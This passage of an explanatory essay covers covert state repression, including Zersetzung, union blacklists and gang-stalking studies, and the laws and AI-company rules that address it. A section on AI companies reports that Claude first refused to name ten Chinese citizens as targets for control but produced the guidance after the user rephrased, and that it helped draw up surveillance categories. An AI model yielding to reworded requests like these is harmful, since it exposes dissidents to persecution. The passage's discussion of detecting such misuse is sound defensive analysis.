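None of this makes the indices wrong, because they were mainly designed to compare abuses that leave evidence. A fall in torture also matters whatever else a government does.

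### The problem of proof for one person

Before the burglary in Media, people who accused the FBI of such tactics could easily sound paranoid. Sanford Ungar, who wrote a book about the FBI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that the stolen files had proved "the worst accusations and conspiracy theories" true.

Former Stasi targets still meet with disbelief. Marheinecke and colleagues report that the targets find this especially painful and that many have no file to show. Unlike former political prisoners, they mostly haven't formed groups, so they are hard for researchers and one another to find. The Stasi also encouraged the belief that it was everywhere, so some East Germans who felt watched may never have been individual targets.

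Most people who report organised harassment in today's democracies are probably not describing real events. In *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)* (2015), Sheridan and James analysed anonymous online questionnaires from 1,040 people who met research definitions of stalking victims. Of these, 128 said an organised group was stalking them. Sheridan and James judged all 128 reports likely to be delusional, compared with 3.9 percent of an equal number of reports about a single stalker.

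This is strong evidence about the typical complaint but weaker evidence about any particular one. The respondents volunteered, and the researchers could not check what had happened to them because the questionnaire was anonymous. Even if the researchers judged every case correctly and the 128 were a random sample, up to about 2 percent of such complaints could be real and the sample could still include none by chance.

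The content of a story doesn't reliably separate the two groups. Sheridan, James and Roth (2020), in *The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)*, studied 50 accounts posted online. Slander or gossip appeared in 34 percent of the accounts. Secret entry into the writer's home, sometimes by intruders who only moved things around, also appeared in 34 percent, possibly including some of the same accounts. The Stasi did both. But 40 percent of the writers also believed that someone was controlling their mind or body from a distance, for which there is no comparable historical evidence.

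Believers in gangstalking often see ordinary events as part of the campaign against them. *Social Semiotics of Gangstalking Evidence Videos on YouTube* gives examples such as a stranger clearing their throat or glancing at them in the street. Because any one of these acts looks innocent, the person can't prove the harassment and nobody else can disprove it. Many also think the aim is to make them seem mentally ill, according to *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)*. A doctor's doubts can then look like further evidence of the plot. A real target of Zersetzung could be in the same position.

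Sheridan and colleagues estimate that 0.66 percent of women and 0.17 percent of men in Western countries may feel stalked by a group at some point in their lives. In a country of 20 million adults, half of them women, that would be about 83,000 people. If all of them complained, along with 5,000 real targets of covert repression, the real targets would make up only about 6 percent of complainants. By this rough estimate, an official who dismissed every complaint would usually be right but would fail all 5,000 real targets.

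Officials and journalists therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on the complainant's interpretation, such as strangers who can confirm a forged invitation, an employer's email that mentions a warning, or five imitation accounts created on the same day. A political motive makes a complaint more plausible but proves little, since a critic of the government can also be delusional.

People who turn out to be mistaken may still need help. The 128 people in the questionnaire study had more symptoms of depression and trauma than those who reported a single stalker. In 16 percent of the online accounts, the writer expressed hatred or violent tendencies, although serious violence seems to be rare.

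### Ways to look for covert campaigns

Pooling reports can reveal a pattern that no single target could prove. At the odds in the earlier hiring example, about 115 of 10,000 job seekers would get 20 rejections in a row by chance, so the teacher's 20 rejections prove little. But if ten of the 40 people who had signed the same petition each had such a run, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce fewer than one on average in a group that size.

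The 40 might have something else in common, such as a trade with few vacancies. People with bad luck are also the most likely to send in a report. Researchers would therefore need to start from the full list of signatories rather than from complaints, and compare the signatories with similar people who hadn't signed. A pool also puts critics' names in one place, where a government could steal them.

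Tests that send employers matched job applications need large samples. If a political detail on a CV cut the interview rate from 20 to 15 percent, researchers would need roughly 900 applications of each kind to have a good chance of detecting it. But a blacklist like the British one targets people by name. Invented applicants aren't on it, so the test could find no discrimination while employers were turning away hundreds of real people.

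Asking an organisation for the data it holds about a person can uncover this kind of file, but the requester has to know whom to ask and what to ask for. Carl Stern needed a stolen page before he could request the right FBI documents, and a rejected builder had never heard of the Consulting Association. A request also can't recover a phone call, a deleted record or a score that nobody stored.

Account forensics, the study of traces that online accounts leave, is best at detecting coordination. Outsiders can compare creation dates, repeated images and unusual phrases, as OpenAI did with the accounts imitating Hui Bo. Platforms can also see private messages, complaints and connection records, and OpenAI acknowledges that only platforms have the evidence needed to check some of the Chinese user's claims. Neither outsiders nor platforms can see a poster near a relative's home or a conversation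 with a landlord. Even a clear match between accounts may identify only a contractor, not the client.

Surveys can measure fear and self-censorship, which the other methods mostly miss, but they are poor at counting rare targets. If one adult in 3,400 is a target, as the official estimate for Zersetzung implies, a random sample of 2,000 people would on average include fewer than one target. Surveying journalists, union officials or activists would work better, though the most frightened people may refuse to answer, as some did in Kazakhstan.

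A survey that asks people whether the government has persecuted them will miss the teacher and include some people with delusions. Researchers could instead ask about lost contracts, refused permits and suspended accounts, then compare critics with colleagues in similar jobs who stay out of politics. If critics lost far more, that would be evidence of a problem, even if nobody surveyed could say who caused it.

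## Laws and company rules that apply

A law can prevent quiet repression, expose it, or compensate the people it harmed. Ian Kerr's blacklist of British construction workers was already illegal when investigators raided his office in 2009, but construction firms had used it for years. As the law firm CMS explained at the time, the Data Protection Act 1998 allowed people to keep records of someone's union membership or political opinions only in very limited circumstances, such as with explicit consent. Companies had to follow the Act as soon as they received such records.

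CMS saw little protection against less formal methods of blacklisting. Private firms were generally free to choose whom they worked with, so a manager who privately warned a friend at another company about a troublesome electrician might break no specific rule on blacklisting. Workers who tried to get round a blacklist also took a legal risk. In a 1970s case, an employer lawfully dismissed a bricklayer known for recruiting union members because he had given a false name and a bogus reference. He had done so because he knew nobody would hire him under his own name.

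### Britain's ban on union blacklists

*The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* forbid anyone to compile, use, sell or supply a "prohibited list". A list is prohibited if it contains details of past or present union members, or of people who have taken part in union activities, and was compiled so that employers or employment agencies could use it to discriminate against people because of their union membership or activities. A person who supplies such a list does not break the ban if they didn't know what it was and couldn't reasonably be expected to know.

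A worker who loses a job, an agency's services or fair treatment for a reason related to a blacklist can complain to an employment tribunal, according to Employment Cases Update's *Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010*. The barrister Weiss (2010) adds that people can also ask a court to stop someone from breaking the ban on blacklists. The ban applies to anyone who uses a prohibited list, whether or not they employ the people on it, so court action could matter to someone like Dave Smith, who lost his tribunal case because Carillion was not legally his employer.

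Kerr's index would almost certainly have been a prohibited list. But the regulations leave enforcement largely to the victims and don't require the keeper of a list to tell the people on it. Most of the people on Kerr's index didn't know it existed.

The ban also covers only lists of trade unionists. Kerr's office kept files on environmental activists too, but a separate list of them would have been outside the regulations. So would a list of student protesters like Canary Mission's, even if employers used it. The teacher in the invented example could use the regulations only if her school had turned against her over union work, so they would not cover her blog about a bus company.

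### Lists made by software or for another purpose

Whether a list is prohibited under the 2010 definition depends on why someone compiled it. Suppose a building contractor has good reasons to record who enters its sites and who reports safety problems. If a manager later searches these records for union representatives to turn away, the records may not count as a prohibited list, because nobody compiled them for that purpose.

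Section 67 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025* addresses this gap. It lets ministers ban the discriminatory use of any list containing details of union members or activists, whatever the list's original purpose, and the sale or supply of a list for such use. They can also treat a person who causes someone else to do something as having done it. That could cover a main contractor that gets a subcontractor or software supplier to reject workers for it. Skanska, for example, had mainly used the blacklist to check people its subcontractors were going to employ.

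The section's wording is broad enough to include a list produced by software, though it doesn't mention software. MyLawyer's *Trade union blacklists* gives the example of a list that AI compiles for another purpose, which would become prohibited once someone sold, supplied or used it to discriminate. The new rules don't apply yet because ministers must first make regulations. Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections* and DWF's *A new era of industrial relations under the Employment Rights Act 2025* both expect the changes in 2027.

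Brightmine and DWF both expect the new rules to cover lists made with predictive technology, but the wording of section 67 may leave out some of the people on them. The section refers to union members and people who "have taken part" in union activities. A program could predict which workers are likely to organise a union next year, and if none of them had ever joined or helped a union, a list of their names arguably wouldn't be covered. Hiring scores may not be covered either, because an employer that sees only a number may never receive anything that looks like a list.

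Finding such software would require inspections, since rejected applicants can't see how it works. The 2025 Act provides for enforcement officers who can enter business premises, examine documents and check how computers and software operate. They need a warrant only to enter homes, whereas the investigators who raided Kerr's office needed one. But officers can use these powers only to enforce the labour laws listed in the Act, so they could use them against a blacklist only if the blacklist rules were among those laws.

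### The right to see a file

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them and where the data came from. The organisation normally has a month to answer. If it gets someone's personal data from another source, it must usually tell that person even if they haven't asked. Britain kept its own version of these rules after leaving the EU.

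Kerr would presumably have ignored that duty, as he ignored the law that did apply to him. Had he obeyed it, every worker on the index would have received a letter and the scheme would have collapsed. The duty is more useful against a company that sells hiring software to many employers, because such a company has to advertise, which lets applicants and regulators find it, and has more to lose. The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

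Access rights can also harm people who gave honest warnings. A worker who reported a colleague for threatening someone might face retaliation if the colleague could read the report. The law therefore allows organisations to withhold some information about other people. A dishonest employer could use this exception as an excuse to hide an informant.

The GDPR also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a hiring-software company could be responsible for a score that 20 employers follow, even though each employer formally makes its own choice.

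In the British, Turkish and American cases, however, people approved the decisions, so a rule against fully automated decisions would not have helped any of the targets, even if it had applied where they lived. Human review also offers little protection when the reviewer accepts nearly every recommendation, as senior US officials did with the student protesters.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and places duties on the suppliers and users of other risky systems. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

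One of them covers social scoring by governments or companies, meaning systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits. It applies only if the score leads to harmful treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban would probably cover the score in Jean Tirole's model, which mixes political loyalty with good conduct, if someone lost a flat or a job because of it. It probably wouldn't cover software that marks applicants down for gaps in employment, since work history is relevant to hiring. The teacher could still be rejected everywhere for a gap that the mayor's office had caused.

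EU law also bans using AI to predict that a particular person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Claude helped a Chinese user draw up categories that included one for people likely to take a grievance to the authorities. The ban wouldn't have covered that category even if EU law had applied, because complaining to the authorities is not a crime. It wouldn't have covered the ByLock list either, because the list required no AI and concerned what people had already done.

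AI that filters job applications or assesses candidates is legal but counts as high-risk. Suppliers have to examine their training data for bias and build systems that keep logs. Employers have to tell applicants that the software is being used and assign competent people to oversee it. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the software's part in a decision that seriously affected them.

The logs may be the most valuable part of this, because an investigator could use them to check whether the people who signed a certain petition had received unusually low scores, which no single applicant could discover. But employers have to keep the logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer, and a target may take years to suspect anything. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for hiring systems would start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed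 delaying them to as late as December 2027, partly because technical standards were not ready. Companies reasonably objected to having to meet the duties without those standards, but applicants would go without the protection in the meantime.

### The exclusion for national security

The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments or their contractors use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. The GDPR has a similar exemption. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

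Suppose a European intelligence service uses a language model to write a dossier on a journalist, and an officer then speaks privately with her editor. The AI Act covers neither the dossier nor the contractor who built the software. If the editor fires her, she might have a claim under employment law, but she would have to link her dismissal to a conversation she doesn't know about.

Her other protection would come from her country's laws on intelligence services, whoever oversees those services, and the European Convention on Human Rights. Yüksel Yalçınkaya won his case under the convention seven years after Turkey dismissed him from his job.

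The AI Act's national security exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for that purpose, so if police also use the software to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. But a court can't decide what the software is for until someone outside the security service learns about it.

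Intelligence services have a serious argument for secrecy. They can't tell suspected spies about their files, and a public register of surveillance tools would help other countries evade them. This justifies hiding a dossier from its subject, but it is a much weaker reason to hide it from a judge, who could review the request in secret. Such review can also fail. Malian law required a court order for some of the records in Lakana 360, but the consultant who built the platform had the software's check for that order removed.

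### Proving harm decades later in Germany

People persecuted in East Germany can apply to the German authorities for official recognition, called rehabilitation, and for compensation. Universität Leipzig's *Gesundheitliche Langzeitfolgen von SED-Unrecht bis heute wirksam* (2024) presents the results of three years of research by four German universities. Jörg Frommer, who started the project, said that former political prisoners often went through years of proceedings without obtaining redress. Some told researchers that applying for compensation had brought back their trauma.

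Bernhard Strauß, the project's spokesperson, praised the network of services in eastern Germany but said there was still much ignorance in counselling and rehabilitation proceedings about East Germany and its ruling party's methods. This is a particular problem for targets of Zersetzung. Most people understand what a prison sentence is, but an official who has never heard of Zersetzung may not see why it matters that objects in a tidy flat were repeatedly moved.

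Targets of Zersetzung also have less evidence than former prisoners, who can usually point to an arrest or a trial. To win compensation for an illness, even a target who finds the Stasi's written plan has to link it to events from more than 35 years ago.

A medical test probably can't establish whether repression made a particular person ill. The Leipzig release reported that people who had experienced Zersetzung still had unusually strong physical and emotional reactions to stress, but the stress test that Marheinecke and colleagues published two years later did not confirm this. An official couldn't use either result to decide an individual case.

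A law can make compensation easier to get by presuming that persecution caused a person's illness once that person has proved the persecution. Some people would then receive compensation for illnesses that had other causes. That seems a smaller injustice than turning away most real victims because the state hid what it did to them, but the presumption doesn't help anyone who can't prove the persecution.

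British construction workers had better evidence because investigators seized the card index. Compensation for quiet repression therefore depends heavily on whether somebody preserved the records.

### What AI companies forbid and can enforce

Some governments that ignore foreign laws still depend on foreign AI companies, which can cut off their access. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using Claude to watch or profile people without their consent, or to violate their civil liberties and human rights, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in some regions, but some users got around this with VPNs.

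In the surveillance cases from 2026, these rules prevented some of the work. The user planning a campaign against Uyghur journalists asked for help with covert questioning and inventing fake personas in bulk, and Claude refused several of these requests. In another case, Anthropic banned users who had more than 255 fake social media accounts ready, and it found no evidence that they had used the accounts against real people before the ban.

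Other refusals were easy to get around. Claude first refused to write the report naming ten Chinese citizens as targets for control, but produced guidance naming them when the user rephrased the request. In Mali, Anthropic's ban came too late to stop Lakana 360.

A company also sets its own rules and can change them. Nobody outside it can check how consistently it enforces them, and a strict company may lose customers to a lenient one. But a company can act within hours on evidence that would never satisfy a court, which is useful when the user works for a government that no court can reach. The risk is that an innocent user may lose an account without a fair hearing.

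### The Citizen Lab proposals

In October 2026, Kate Pundyk, Siena Anstis and Marcus Michaelsen of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital threats to civil society, urged AI companies to treat transnational repression as a separate threat from domestic surveillance and influence campaigns. They based their proposals on the United Nations' guiding principles for business, under which companies should address human-rights harm they are involved in.

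The first proposal was more disclosure. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may encounter operations like those Anthropic described, but outsiders can't compare the companies because there is no standard reporting format. A common format could require each company to state how confident it is that a government was involved and whether anyone warned the targets. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* found no public reply from Anthropic or the other three companies to the proposals by 8 November.

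Pundyk and colleagues also want companies to notify the people and communities at risk. Google and Apple already warn users they believe state-backed attackers have targeted. In autumn 2026, Apple's warnings about commercial spyware reached people in 99 countries, according to Starks (2026), *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*. Apple can send a message to the phone under attack, but an AI company often has only a name in a dossier, and that person may never have used its product. The researchers therefore suggest warning whole communities, in a language and format they can understand.

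A warning like this could have helped the Uyghur journalists prepare for a wave of false complaints. It would be much more dangerous for the ten people in China, because a message from an American company could make the police more suspicious of them. Warnings can also frighten people unnecessarily. If Anthropic told every Tibetan exile group that a Chinese office was writing dossiers, many members who were not in any file might stop speaking out. Warning everyone could be right when a specific attack seems likely, but a vague warning might help the government silence people.

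To improve detection, the researchers recommend looking for combinations of requests rather than obvious words about repression. A user who monitors social media accounts may be doing market research, but one who also locates the account holders, infers their politics and looks for their weaknesses is more likely to be preparing to put pressure on them. This method should catch some users who rephrase a request after a refusal, because rewording it doesn't change the pattern.

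Some cases of digital repression abroad have led to physical harm, followed by lawsuits or criminal investigations. The researchers' final proposal, according to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應*, is that companies preserve detailed records of such incidents, including any evidence of who was responsible. A target of the Chinese police programme could use these records to show who ordered a forged court document or a false obituary.

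### The users that detection would expose

A company can look for patterns of repression only by monitoring how people use its product. Suppose it has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are preparing to harm political targets. Software that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users would flag 900 of the 1,000 and about 100,000 other people. Fewer than 1 percent of the flagged users would be preparing to harm political targets.

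If employees read those accounts, they would see medical questions, family quarrels and work secrets from tens of thousands of innocent people. Knowing this, some users might stop asking sensitive questions. Companies could reduce the intrusion by running a second software check and showing employees only the relevant conversations, but they would miss more real cases.

The innocent users flagged would tend to be people who investigate repression. A journalist exposing a network of fake accounts or a human-rights group documenting attacks on dissidents also monitors social media, works out where people are and infers their political loyalties. Citizen Lab's researchers could be flagged too.

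Storing evidence is also risky, because the records of an attack on a dissident contain the dissident's personal details, which a government could demand through a court or steal. Pundyk and colleagues acknowledge that the law on what companies should keep varies by country and remains disputed. Keeping records only of confirmed cases, and separating the targets' details from the attacker's requests, would limit the danger. Anthropic also shares intelligence with authorities where it considers this appropriate, so it has to be sure that those authorities aren't connected with the harassers.

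### Export controls and governments abroad

Export controls require companies to get a licence before selling certain products abroad. EU rules from 2021 cover technology specially designed for covert surveillance. Even if such a product isn't on the official list, the seller needs a licence once authorities have told it that the buyer may use the product for internal repression.

These rules could stop a European company from selling Mali a finished platform like Lakana 360. But a consultant in Bamako apparently built Lakana 360 with a subscription to a general-purpose language model, so nobody had to export the platform. Such a model has many ordinary uses and is hardly "specially designed" for surveillance. A government could instead restrict access to all advanced models, but that would also cut off journalists, dissidents and ordinary businesses in the restricted countries. It also wouldn't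 affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or the Chinese models that Chinese police appear to use in China.

Starks reports that governments were nearing final negotiations in October 2026 in the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to set guidelines for the use of commercial hacking tools. Rights groups were pressing for stricter accountability. The guidelines might help someone whose phone a government had hacked, but many of the dossiers written with Claude used public posts and needed no hacking.

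Someone harassed from abroad can rarely sue the government responsible. Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) summarises the obstacles described in a journal article by Anstis and Michaelsen. Foreign states and officials often have legal immunity, courts have limited power over acts outside their territory, and governments may not want to offend a strategic partner. Anstis and Michaelsen propose clarifying how human-rights duties apply across borders and strengthening the UN's review of governments. They also want democracies to respond the same way whichever country is responsible, and to put victims' safety ahead of that country's strategic importance.

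A European Parliament resolution in late 2025 proposed a comprehensive definition of transnational repression, including its digital forms, according to ECNL (2026), a European organisation that works on civil-society law. The resolution doesn't create a crime or a right to compensation, but a shared definition could help police in different countries recognise and record the same kind of complaint. A dissident who reports a false obituary or an impostor's phone call might then be more likely to get an investigation into who was behind it.
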